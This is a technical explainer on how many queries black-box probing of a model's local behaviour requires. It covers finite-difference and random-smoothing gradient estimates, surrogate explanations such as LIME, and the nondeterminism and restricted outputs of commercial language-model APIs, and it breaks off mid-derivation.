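# How Many Queries Black-Box Probing of a Model's Local Behavior Requires

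## What is a query, and what counts as a model's local behavior?

Black-box probing means studying a model only through its inputs and outputs. The prober sends an input, reads the output, changes the input a little and sends it again. Customers, regulators and outside researchers often have only this kind of access, because they reach commercial models through an API, an interface that only accepts inputs and returns outputs. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) treats this as typical inside companies too, since they often rent their language models from a third party.

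The alternative is white-box access, which exposes the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the intermediate values on the way to an output) and its gradients (explained below). Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need this deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any auditor should get at least black-box access, partly because calling an AI system repeatedly is easy. Neither position establishes how much an auditor can learn from a given number of calls.

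Mathematically, the model is a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $f(x)$, and a query is one call to $f$ on one chosen input. Measuring effort in queries comes from optimization theory, where Nemirovski and Yudin modeled the hidden function as an "oracle" that returns information only at the points submitted to it (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026, *How to Look Inside the Black Box*). *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) distinguishes a zeroth-order oracle, which returns $f(x)$, from a first-order oracle, which also returns the gradient. Black-box probing has access only to a zeroth-order oracle. The query count excludes any computing the prober does between calls. Sending the same input twice counts as two queries, which matters when the model's outputs are partly random.

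A model can answer a query with a score, a label or text. An image classifier might return a probability of 0.83 that a photograph contains a lion, or just the word "lion". A change to the photograph might lower the probability from 0.83 to 0.81 without changing the label, so a label usually gives much less information per query than a score. Language models return text, and some APIs also return the probabilities of candidate next words.

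### Two ways to change an input

If the input consists of numbers, the prober can add a small amount, called the step size $h$, to one of them or to many at once. In a photograph, a step makes a pixel slightly brighter or darker. InceptionV3, an image classifier from Google, normally takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels in three color channels, so the prober can change 268,203 separate numbers.

The other way is to take parts of the input out. The prober divides the input into $d$ pieces and writes a mask, a list of $d$ zeros and ones in which 1 keeps a piece and 0 replaces it. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, write the input for query number $t$ as

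$$x^{(t)} = x \odot z_t + x_{\text{base}} \odot (1 - z_t)$$

where $z_t$ is the mask, $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $x_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline, the content that stands in for whatever is missing. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, illustrate this with a picture cut into 72 superpixels, which are patches of similar color. Each patch either stays or gives way to a flat patch of its own average color, or to black. Those 72 pieces allow about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ different masks. The baseline matters as well: if a patch is already almost uniform, swapping in its average color changes next to nothing, and the patch will look unimportant even if the model relies on it.

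Prompts leave the prober less choice of small changes, because no word lies 0.01 away from "bad" and API customers normally can't access the numerical vectors that a language model substitutes for words. The prober therefore masks words, which here means deleting them. Suppose a model gives the sentence "The food was not bad" a 0.70 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.05 without "not", 0.40 without "bad", and 0.50 without either word (these numbers are invented). Nobody would write "The food was not", so it is unclear what the model's response to it shows about the original sentence. *LIME-LLM* (2026) argues that masking single words often destroys the text when meaning depends on several words together, and instead has a language model fill the gaps with fluent alternatives. This raised ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking quality, by 34 to 135 percent over the standard word-deletion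 method.

The neighborhood is the set of changed inputs that count as close to the original. It might contain every image in which no pixel differs by more than 0.01, or every version of a prompt with at most two words missing. Some methods instead give more weight to inputs closer to the original, without a cutoff. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method of this kind. Under the default weights that Garreau and Mardaoui give for images, a picture with half its superpixels removed counts about half as much as the intact picture, and one with nine tenths removed counts about 2 percent as much. The prober chooses these cutoffs and weights, and nothing in the model determines them.

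### Slopes, and how fast they change

Take a toy lender whose probability of approving a loan depends only on income, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$f(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$$

At an income of 0.2, the approval probability is 0.104 and the slope of the curve is 0.96, meaning that a tiny rise in income raises the probability by 0.96 times as much. With one input, this slope is the gradient. A prober who cannot see the formula can take a step of $h = 0.01$, read off 0.1138 at an income of 0.21, and divide the change in output by the step, which gives 0.98. This estimate differs slightly from the true slope because the curve bends.

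The Lipschitz constant, $L$, is the largest ratio of output change to input change in a region. The lender's curve has a maximum slope of 1.5, in the middle, so $L = 1.5$ over the whole range. Two applicants whose incomes differ by 0.1 therefore differ by at most 0.15 in approval probability. The smoothness constant, $\beta$, is the largest ratio of slope change to input change. Here $\beta = 6$, so the slope changes by at most 0.06 between two incomes 0.01 apart. Both constants depend on the region as well as the function. Between incomes of 0.1 and 0.3, $L$ falls to 1.26 and $\beta$ to 4.8.

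With $d$ inputs the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is a list of $d$ slopes, one for each input number when only that number moves. The constants are then the smallest values for which, at all points $x$ and $y$ in the region,

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\| \le \beta\,\|x - y\|.$$

The double bars stand for a distance, which can be measured in more than one way. Chewi first states the Lipschitz condition with the largest change in any single coordinate, while Gasnikov and colleagues use ordinary straight-line distance for the gradient condition. If 10,000 coordinates each change by 0.01, the distance is 0.01 by the first measure and 1 by the second, so reading a constant with the wrong distance can cause a hundredfold error. The notation also differs, since Gasnikov and colleagues write $L$ for the constant that Chewi calls $\beta$.

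Not every model has a finite $\beta$. Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The resulting function has kinks where the slope jumps, so $\beta$ is not finite on any region that contains a kink, although $L$ is. With binary masks, each piece is either kept or replaced, so there is no slope and the prober can only compare outputs.

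Without these constants, a slope is of little use. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of candidate functions than the model's prediction alone does. They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels. If the prober knows only that $f$ is differentiable, even the exact gradient at a point is uninformative, because differentiable functions with the same value and gradient there can differ almost arbitrarily a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative once slopes and curvature have limits. This result concerns a very large class of functions, and a trained model may be much smoother than the worst of them. But an API does not report $L$ or $\beta$, so the prober has to assume them, estimate them, or persuade the developer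 to disclose them, a remedy Günther and colleagues propose among others.

### Six meanings of "local behavior"

People who ask how a model behaves near an input may have quite different targets in mind. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1) to show how an explanation can change while the model stays the same. The same function also distinguishes most of these targets from one another.

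| Target | What the prober wants to know | Result for $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the point | The gradient | (1, 1) |
| Average linear trend nearby | The coefficients of the best-fitting linear model | (½, ½), over the four ways of keeping each input or setting it to zero |
| Score for each piece | How much of the output each piece accounts for | (½, ½) against the baseline (0, 0); (0, 1) against the baseline (1, 0) |
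| Interactions | The joint effect beyond the sum of separate effects | 1, against the baseline (0, 0) |
| Worst case in a region | The largest possible change in output | 0.21, if each input may move by up to 0.1 |
| Full map of the region | The output at every point | The whole surface |

Against a baseline of (0, 0), neither input has an effect without the other, so they share the credit equally. Against (1, 0), only the second input has changed, so it gets all the credit. Sarpong and Commey regard both results as valid because they belong to different comparisons. An attribution, which gives each piece a score, is therefore incomplete until the prober names the baseline.

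An interaction between two pieces is the output with both present, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. For "not" and "bad" in the restaurant sentence, the interaction is 0.70 − 0.40 − 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.75, which separate scores for the two words cannot express.

A function's slope at a point can differ greatly from its trend over an interval around that point. The function $x + 0.01\sin(200x)$ stays within 0.01 of a straight line of slope 1, yet its slope at zero is 3. Its average trend over the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is 1.00 to two decimals. The trend is the better measure of how a model responds to realistic changes in the input, but studying the effect of minute changes requires the slope.

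A local surrogate is a simple model fitted to the outputs near one input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all amount to fitting a linear surrogate and differ only in the neighborhood and in how they penalize errors. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing credit. The paper also proved that however well a surrogate fits one neighborhood, there is another in which its error is at least as large as the gap between $f$ and the whole class of simple models. The proof builds that second neighborhood around a deliberately bad point, which may not matter in practice. Even so, the result means that no explanation can be called the best until the neighborhood is specified.

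Worst cases are a different kind of property from anything based on an average, because a single masked picture among the $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ could flip the classifier's label without detectably changing the average trend.

### What a number of queries refers to

To say that "a thousand queries are enough", the prober must first fix the target, the tolerance $\epsilon$ (the error she will accept) and the failure probability $\delta$ (the chance she will accept of a larger error). The sample complexity is then the smallest number of queries $T$ with which some procedure can estimate the target to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, for every function in an agreed class. The term comes from machine learning, where it refers to the number of training examples. Optimization theorists use the term "query complexity" instead.

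The number of queries is defined over an agreed class of functions because, as Chewi points out, the best algorithm for a single known function simply prints the solution. A procedure that prints "0.96" without any query is correct for the toy lender at an income of 0.2 but useless for other lenders. The definition therefore requires a procedure to succeed on every function in the class, for instance all functions with $\beta$ at most 6, and the resulting count is the number of queries needed for the hardest one. A particular model may need far fewer, though the prober will not usually know that beforehand.

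Gasnikov and colleagues warn that requiring a small average error is not equivalent to requiring a small error with high probability. For example, an estimate that is exact 99 percent of the time and off by 100 otherwise meets any error tolerance with a failure probability of 1 percent, but its average error is 1.

It also matters whether the tolerance measures distance from the model's output or from the best linear fit to it. Karakaya and Ercetin separate two reasons why a linear surrogate fails to match the outputs: random noise in the model's answers, and misfit, the part of $f$ that is not linear. Repeating queries averages out the noise but does not reduce the misfit. In the $x_1 x_2$ example, the best linear fit over all four masks predicts 0.75 at (1, 1), where the true output is 1. A prober who has tried every mask and knows this fit exactly would still be off by 0.25 there.

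### Who chooses the inputs

Queries are non-adaptive if the prober can choose them all before making the first call, which lets her send them all at once. LIME and KernelSHAP use non-adaptive queries, drawing their masks independently from a fixed distribution. Adaptive queries depend on earlier answers. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) describes an adaptive procedure that keeps a running estimate of the explanation and favors changes to the input in the directions where that estimate is most uncertain.

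How much adaptive querying helps depends on the target. Suppose the lender reveals only "approve" or "refuse", and the cut-off lies at one of the 1,024 borders between 1,025 equal income bands. A prober who tests the middle of the remaining range each time finds the right border in 10 queries, while a list fixed in advance needs 1,023. Adaptive querying may help much less when the target is a smooth curve and the answers are scores. Each adaptive query also has to wait for earlier answers.

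Sometimes the prober does not choose the inputs. Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, contrast methods such as LIME, which generate new points around each input they explain, with methods such as MAPLE, which reuse one fixed set of realistic data and give more weight to nearby points. Using real data avoids nonsensical inputs like "The food was not", but it can leave very few points near the input being explained. A log of 100,000 loan decisions might contain only three applicants who resemble the one in dispute, and a surrogate fitted to those three may be wrong about a fourth. Sample complexity in this setting is the number of records required, which rises as the neighborhood narrows because a smaller share of the log falls inside it.

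## How many queries does it take to measure the slope at one point?

The direct way to measure a gradient is to move one input number at a time. The prober queries the original input $x$, adds a step $h$ to the first number and queries again, puts it back, adds $h$ to the second number, and so on through all $d$ of them. Her estimate of the slope for input number $i$ is the forward difference

$$g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h},$$

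where $e_i$ is a list with 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. All $d$ estimates share the query at $x$, so the full gradient takes $d + 1$ queries. For the 268,203 numbers in an InceptionV3 picture, that makes 268,204.

The error comes from curvature. By Taylor's theorem, $f(x + he_i)$ equals $f(x)$ plus $h$ times the true slope, plus a remainder of at most $\beta h^2/2$. Dividing by $h$ leaves an error of at most $\beta h/2$ in each estimated slope. The whole list is therefore off by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\beta h/2$ in straight-line distance, a bound that halves when the step $h$ is halved.

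Central differences also take a step backward:

$$g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

The curvature term is the same in both outputs and cancels. The remaining error in each slope is at most $Mh^2/6$, where $M$ limits how fast the second derivatives change, as $\beta$ does for the slopes. The formula doesn't use the output at $x$, so the method takes $2d$ queries.

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2$ has output 7 and gradient (8, 3) at the point (1, 2). With $h = 0.1$, the outputs at (1.1, 2) and (1, 2.1) are 7.81 and 7.30, so forward differences give (8.1, 3.0) from three queries. The first slope is 0.1 too high because $f$ curves in $x_1$, and the second is exact because $f$ is linear in $x_2$. Central differences need two more outputs, 6.21 at (0.9, 2) and 6.70 at (1, 1.9), and give (8, 3) exactly. They are exact for every quadratic function, since $M$ is then zero.

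Using more points along each axis cancels more error terms. Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg (2026) give a formula in *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* that uses four points per axis, for a total of $4d$ queries, and has an error that shrinks with $h^4$. It requires a smoother function than formulas with fewer points do.

### Why about $d$ queries are unavoidable

No cleverer choice of inputs gets around this cost. Suppose a prober has made $T$ queries, at points $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $T$ is at most $d$. The $T - 1$ steps that lead from $y_1$ to the other points span at most $d - 1$ dimensions, so some direction $w$ is perpendicular to all of them. Now compare $f$ with

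$$\tilde f(y) = f(y) + c\, w \cdot (y - y_1),$$

where $w$ has length 1 and $c$ is any number at all. The added term is zero at every point she has queried, so the two functions give her identical answers, yet their slopes along $w$ differ by $c$. Adaptive querying does not help, because identical answers lead her to the same next query. Nor does knowing $\beta$, because adding a linear term leaves $\beta$ unchanged. She therefore needs at least $d + 1$ queries, which is exactly what forward differences use.

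In the example above, a prober who queries only (1, 2) and (1.1, 2) cannot distinguish $f$ from $x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2 + 100(x_2 - 2)$, whose slope along $x_2$ is 103 instead of 3. The argument assumes that the gradient may point in any direction, and it fails if she knows that only a few slopes are nonzero.

Accepting a rough answer saves little. Suppose someone measures the slopes along $s$ random perpendicular directions and assumes a slope of zero in all the others. The relative error is the length of the error divided by the length of the true gradient. The 2026 review by Berahas and colleagues shows that the square of this relative error averages $(d - s)/d$. With 1,000 inputs, reducing that average to 0.25, which corresponds to a relative error of one half, takes 750 directions and 751 queries.

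Sometimes a prober can see only which of two inputs has the higher output, not the scores themselves. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, cite earlier proofs that on the order of $d \log(1/\epsilon)$ exact comparisons are necessary and sufficient to find the direction of the gradient to within a small error $\epsilon$. If the comparisons are noisy, the number needed can grow with the square of $d$. No number of comparisons can determine the gradient's length, because $f$ and $2f$ rank all inputs in the same order.

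### Directions other than the axes

Linear interpolation lets the prober step from $x$ in any $d$ directions, not just along the axes, as long as none of them is a linear combination of the others. It finds the linear function that passes through all $d + 1$ outputs and calculates its slopes. The prober can therefore reuse earlier queries close to $x$ and add queries only in the missing directions.

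The slope estimate can be less accurate when the directions are poorly spread. *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (Berahas, Choromanski and colleagues, 2019) proves that the error is at most $\|Q^{-1}\|$ times the bound for forward differences, where the rows of $Q$ are the directions. For perpendicular directions of length 1, this factor is 1, so rotating the axes doesn't change the error bound. For two directions of length 1 in the plane, 10 degrees apart, the factor is about 8.

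### Averaging over random directions

Gaussian smoothing allows any number of directions. The prober draws $N$ lists $u_1, \dots, u_N$, each made of $d$ random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and computes

$$g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{f(x + h u_i) - f(x)}{h}\, u_i.$$

Each term is a random direction multiplied by the slope measured along it. Sphere smoothing instead uses random directions of length 1 and multiplies the average by $d$ to make up for their shorter length. Either method takes $N + 1$ queries, or $2N$ if the prober steps both ways. Subtracting $f(x)$ doesn't change the long-run average, but without it the random scatter would grow without limit as $h$ shrinks.

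The long-run average is the gradient of a smoothed version of $f$, whose value at $x$ is the average of $f$ over a Gaussian cloud of points around $x$, or over a ball of radius $h$ in the sphere version. It differs from the gradient of $f$ by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\beta h$ for the Gaussian cloud and $\beta h$ for the ball. The step size therefore determines whether the prober measures the slope at $x$ or the trend around it. For $x + 0.01\sin(200x)$ at zero, Gaussian smoothing with $h = 0.001$ gives a long-run average of 2.96, close to the slope of 3, while $h = 0.02$ gives 1.00, the average trend.

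A finite sample scatters around that target, and the scatter grows with $d$. With the gradient (8, 3) again and a step too small for curvature to matter, the slope along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 7.2. Multiplying it by the direction and by $d = 2$ gives (8.64, 11.52), a poor estimate. The perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) has a slope of −4.6 and gives (7.36, −5.52), which is equally poor. But the two estimates average to exactly (8, 3), because the errors of perpendicular directions cancel. Independent random draws are not exactly perpendicular to one another, so their errors cancel slowly.

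In high dimensions, almost any random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the vector it contributes to the estimate is nearly all error. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2021) shows that for a linear function in $d$ dimensions, the squared relative error of the Gaussian estimator with $N$ random directions averages exactly $(d + 1)/N$. With $N = d$ this is about 1, the same error as reporting a gradient of zero without making any queries.

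The error comes more from the averaging than from the queries. Interpolation along the same $d$ Gaussian directions would recover the gradient of a linear function exactly, because it solves $d$ equations for $d$ unknowns. Some recent methods keep the directions random but make them perpendicular. For instance, *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) uses complete sets of randomly rotated axes, which takes $2d$ queries per set in the simplest version.

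Multiplying by $d$ also increases the error. With $s$ perpendicular random directions, scaling the result up by $d/s$ makes it correct on average, but according to the 2026 review, it raises the squared relative error from $(d - s)/d$ to $(d - s)/s$. When $s = 100$ and $d = 1{,}000$, the squared relative error rises from 0.9 to 9.

### How the methods compare

In 2021, Berahas and colleagues derived formulas for how many directions each method needs to keep the relative error below $\theta$. For the random methods, this has to hold with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The last column of the table shows the results for 1,000 inputs, with $\theta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

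| Method | Directions that suffice | Queries in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward differences | $d$ | 1,001 |
| Central differences | $d$ | 2,000 |
| Linear interpolation | $d$ | 1,001 |
| Gaussian smoothing | $\frac{36d}{\delta\theta^2} + \frac{3d+24}{16\delta}$ | 1.44 million |
| Gaussian smoothing, central | $\frac{36d}{\delta\theta^2} + \frac{d+15}{48\delta}$ | 2.88 million |
| Sphere smoothing | $\left[\frac{24d}{\theta^2} + \frac{8d}{3\theta} + \frac{3d}{8} + \frac{\sqrt d}{3} + \frac{13}{6}\right]\ln\frac{d+1}{\delta}$ | 937,000 |
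| Sphere smoothing, central | $\left[\frac{24d}{\theta^2} + \frac{8d}{3\theta} + \frac{d}{24} + \frac{\sqrt d}{9} + \frac{17}{24}\right]\ln\frac{d+1}{\delta}$ | 1.87 million |

The counts near a million are upper bounds on the number of queries needed, and far fewer may be enough. They come from simplified formulas, and the paper's more detailed versions lower the one-sided Gaussian count to about 386,000 and the one-sided sphere count to about 265,000. The Gaussian bound also relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance and therefore puts $\delta$ in the denominator. Berahas and colleagues say this dependence on $\delta$ is probably too pessimistic.

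For exact outputs, the paper's own results imply that a much lower figure, about 4,600 Gaussian directions, is enough. With a tiny step, any smooth function is practically linear near $x$, and the paper derives the mean and spread of the squared error for linear functions. With 4,600 directions, the squared relative error has a mean of 0.218 and a standard deviation of 0.011, so the permitted value of 0.25 is three standard deviations above the mean. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's, limits the chance of exceeding 0.25 to $1/(1 + 3^2)$, or 0.1.

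In the other direction, Berahas and colleagues prove that Gaussian smoothing needs more than

$$\frac{(1 - 2\sqrt{\delta})(d + 1)}{\theta^2}$$

directions when $d$ is at least 15 and $\delta$ is below one quarter. In the example this comes to 1,472. The true requirement for exact outputs thus lies between 1,472 and 4,600 directions, or roughly 1.5 to 4.6 times the cost of forward differences. The 2019 paper by Berahas and colleagues had put the requirement at more than $2d/(\theta^2\delta)$, which would be 80,000, but that figure came from an analysis of the variance and is not a real minimum.

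The gap widens when the prober wants more accuracy. For a relative error of 0.1, Gaussian smoothing needs about 100,000 directions, because its error falls only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Forward differences still need 1,001 queries, but with a smaller step.

The experiments in the 2021 comparison fit these estimates. In 10,000 simulated runs on a linear function with 32 inputs, Gaussian smoothing had a relative error below one half only about half the time, even with 128 directions, four times the number of inputs. With a single direction, the relative error was never below 1. A larger test used 69 standard functions and 5,330 points along the paths of an optimizer. The next table gives the share of those points at which the relative error was below one half. The third column is for exact outputs and a step of 0.00001. The fourth is for outputs with errors of up to 0.0001, using whichever of four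 step sizes worked best for each method.

| Method | Queries | Exact outputs | Outputs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward differences | $d + 1$ | 95.1% | 59.0% |
| Central differences | $2d$ | 98.8% | 91.5% |
| Interpolation, random directions | $d + 1$ | 91.4% | 38.1% |
| Gaussian smoothing | $4d + 1$ | 49.7% | 32.7% |
| Gaussian smoothing | $8d + 1$ | 84.0% | 62.6% |
| Sphere smoothing | $8d + 1$ | 93.6% | 71.3% |
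| Sphere smoothing, central | $16d$ | 97.1% | 90.7% |

With imperfect outputs, smoothing over $8d$ directions gave better estimates than forward differences but took about eight times as many queries. Central differences did better than either, using $2d$ queries. Interpolation did worse because its directions were random and some sets were badly spread.

### How small should the step be?

With exact outputs a smaller step is always better, at least on paper. Real outputs have errors, if only from rounding. Suppose each output differs from a smooth function by at most $\epsilon_f$. The difference of two outputs can then be off by $2\epsilon_f$, and dividing by $h$ magnifies this. For forward differences the total error is at most

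$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\beta h}{2} + \frac{2\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon_f}{h}.$$

The first term shrinks with the step and the second grows. Their sum is smallest at

$$h = 2\sqrt{\epsilon_f/\beta}, \qquad \text{where it equals} \qquad 2\sqrt{d\,\beta\,\epsilon_f}.$$

The toy lender from the first section has $\beta = 6$ and, at an income of 0.2, a slope of 0.96. Suppose its API rounds approval probabilities to two decimals, so that $\epsilon_f = 0.005$. A step of 0.001 gives an estimated slope of 0, because both outputs round to 0.10. If they had rounded to adjacent values, the estimate would have been 10. The rule gives a step of about 0.06, for which the outputs are 0.10 and 0.17. The estimated slope is then 1.17, which differs from the true slope by less than the guaranteed maximum of 0.35. Repeating the queries would not improve the estimate, because the same input always returns the same rounded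 output.

For central differences, the best step is $\sqrt[3]{3\epsilon_f/M}$. The lender has $M = 12$, so the step is about 0.108 and the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.07. The two outputs round to 0.23 and 0.02, which gives a slope of 0.97. With a single input, both methods take two queries, so the prober has no reason to prefer forward differences. With many inputs, central differences take almost twice as many queries, but the test results above suggest that the extra queries are usually worthwhile when outputs are coarse.

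Both rules require values for $\epsilon_f$ and for $\beta$ or $M$, and a bad guess can make the estimate fail at more points. In the test with output errors of up to 0.0001, forward differences succeeded at 42 percent of the points with a step of 0.01, 59 percent with 0.001 and 31 percent with 0.0001.

The remaining error also grows with the number of inputs. With the lender's constants, the forward-difference error bound rises from 0.35 to 11 at 1,000 inputs, so the estimate is useful only if the gradient is considerably longer than 11. For the same output error and $\theta$, the guarantees for Gaussian smoothing at 1,000 inputs require a gradient about 95 times as long as those for forward differences. Random noise can reverse this ranking. In *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025), where the noise depends on the input, random sphere directions need fewer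 samples than steps along the axes.

### Why optimizers get by with two queries a step

Many optimization algorithms never measure a full gradient. Bollapragada, Karamanli and Wild (2024), in *Derivative-Free Optimization via Adaptive Sampling Strategies*, trace the idea to Spall's SPSA method, which makes two queries per step regardless of the number of inputs. Measuring the full gradient takes at least $d + 1$ queries, but an optimizer can use fewer because it only has to make progress, and the slope along almost any direction is enough to find a way downhill.

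Suppose the optimizer wants to reduce $f$. It measures the slope $s$ along one random direction $u$ of length 1 and moves by $-(s/\beta)\,u$. The limit on curvature guarantees that $f$ falls by at least $s^2/(2\beta)$. Averaged over all directions, $s^2$ equals $\|\nabla f\|^2/d$, so the guaranteed fall is on average

$$\frac{\|\nabla f\|^2}{2\beta d}.$$

A step along the full gradient guarantees $d$ times as much progress as a two-query step but takes $d + 1$ queries. With 1,000 inputs, a thousand two-query steps use 2,000 queries and make roughly the same guaranteed progress as one full step, which uses 1,001. Each two-query step is nearly worthless as a measurement of the gradient, with a typical relative error of 0.9995. Optimization still works because later steps go in other directions and make up for what each one misses. A prober who wants the slopes at one fixed input would have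 to measure all those directions at that input, which again takes about $d$ queries.

Optimization methods that use few queries per step need more steps. Bollapragada and colleagues found that random methods using only a few directions per step typically need $d$ times as many steps as finite differences. In the worst case, total queries grow as slowly as possible with $d$ when the method moves along randomly chosen axes, while Gaussian and sphere smoothing tend to need $d$ times as many. In their experiments, however, smoothing did better than random axes when each step used few directions. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) also reports that directions drawn without any structure save queries at each step but give worse gradient estimates and permit only smaller steps.

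Randomness can still help an optimizer for a different reason. In the 2021 comparison, forward differences did poorly on some reinforcement learning tasks, in which a program learns by trial and error. Berahas and colleagues attribute this to the search getting stuck at a point that was only locally the best. Using perpendicular directions in a random rotation avoided the problem and also worked better than using Gaussian directions, even though in theory it gives no more accurate a gradient estimate than using the ordinary axes.

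## How many more queries do random or text-only answers require?

The step-size rule for slopes assumes that every output lies within a fixed distance of a smooth function. A deployed language model can return different text each time it receives the same prompt, and the caller often gets only the text. Averaging repeated calls reduces this randomness but takes more queries.

### Where the randomness comes from

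A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. The server then draws the next token at random with these probabilities. At a temperature of zero it always takes the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable, at least in theory, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts it.

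In practice some randomness remains, because computers round when they add, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that an AI company's server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores when the server is busy. If the top two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one ranks first, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, makes the sampling repeatable but doesn't remove the batch effects.

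Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two random calls would agree less than 8 percent of the time. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A prober who compares short answers may therefore see far less of this noise than one who compares long ones.

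The laboratory then replaced the server's arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56 percent drop in throughput when one request in a batch needed deterministic output, and suggests that this slowdown may be why companies rarely use the method outside debugging and verification.

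A model's token probabilities are noisiest for prompts on which the model is undecided. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four open models 50 times on the same prompts while varying the other prompts in the batch. About 90 percent of the token probabilities they tracked moved by less than 0.01 percentage points, but about 1 percent moved by as much as 5 points. The large movements occurred at probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The noise in the scores $z_i$ was similar at all probabilities, but when two tokens compete, a small change in score moves the probability by $p(1-p)$ times as much. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$.

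*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the top token's probability, averaged over the tokens of answers to competition mathematics problems. It was between 0.003 and 0.006 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and below 0.001 in FP16, which keeps more digits.

### What the leading interfaces return

Developers used to have two ways of limiting the noise. They could set the temperature to zero, and some APIs returned logprobs, the logarithms of the token probabilities. Google introduced logprobs for Gemini models on its cloud platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Several leading models of 2026 offer neither option.

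OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and logprobs settings from every request unless the reasoning effort is "none", a level that GPT-6 Astra does not support. Some smaller models in the family, such as GPT-6 Luna, support it. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature permitted for that Anthropic model on Amazon's cloud. An older Anthropic API reference allowed any value from 0 to 1 but warned that results would not be fully deterministic even at 0.

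Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts a temperature setting but ignores it, according to a blog post by Schmalbach that summarizes Google's migration guide. The evidence on Gemini's logprobs comes from users of Google's developer forum. One thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes the error message returned when logprobs are requested from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Another, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no logprobs, while the older 2.5 Flash still returns them.

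A prober of such a model must treat each text as one random draw at a temperature she did not choose. Hidden reasoning adds to the variation, because the final answer also depends on intermediate text that may differ from call to call. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that developers cannot switch off the model's thinking.

### The cost of averaging

If each call returns the true output plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and the errors of different calls are independent, then the average of $n$ calls has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt n$. Whether the errors are independent depends on the server. Calls sent in one burst may run under the same batch conditions and share part of their error, so it's safer to spread them out.

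For a central difference, the prober makes $N$ calls, half at $x + h$ and half at $x - h$. The random error of the estimated slope has a standard deviation of $s/(h\sqrt N)$, and curvature adds an error of at most $Mh^2/6$. If she allows each of them half of the tolerance $\epsilon$, the second condition fixes the step and the first then fixes the number of calls:

$$h = \sqrt{\frac{3\epsilon}{M}}, \qquad N = \frac{4s^2}{h^2\epsilon^2} = \frac{4}{3}\cdot\frac{s^2 M}{\epsilon^3}.$$

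For a forward difference the standard deviation is $2s/(h\sqrt N)$ and the curvature error at most $\beta h/2$, which gives

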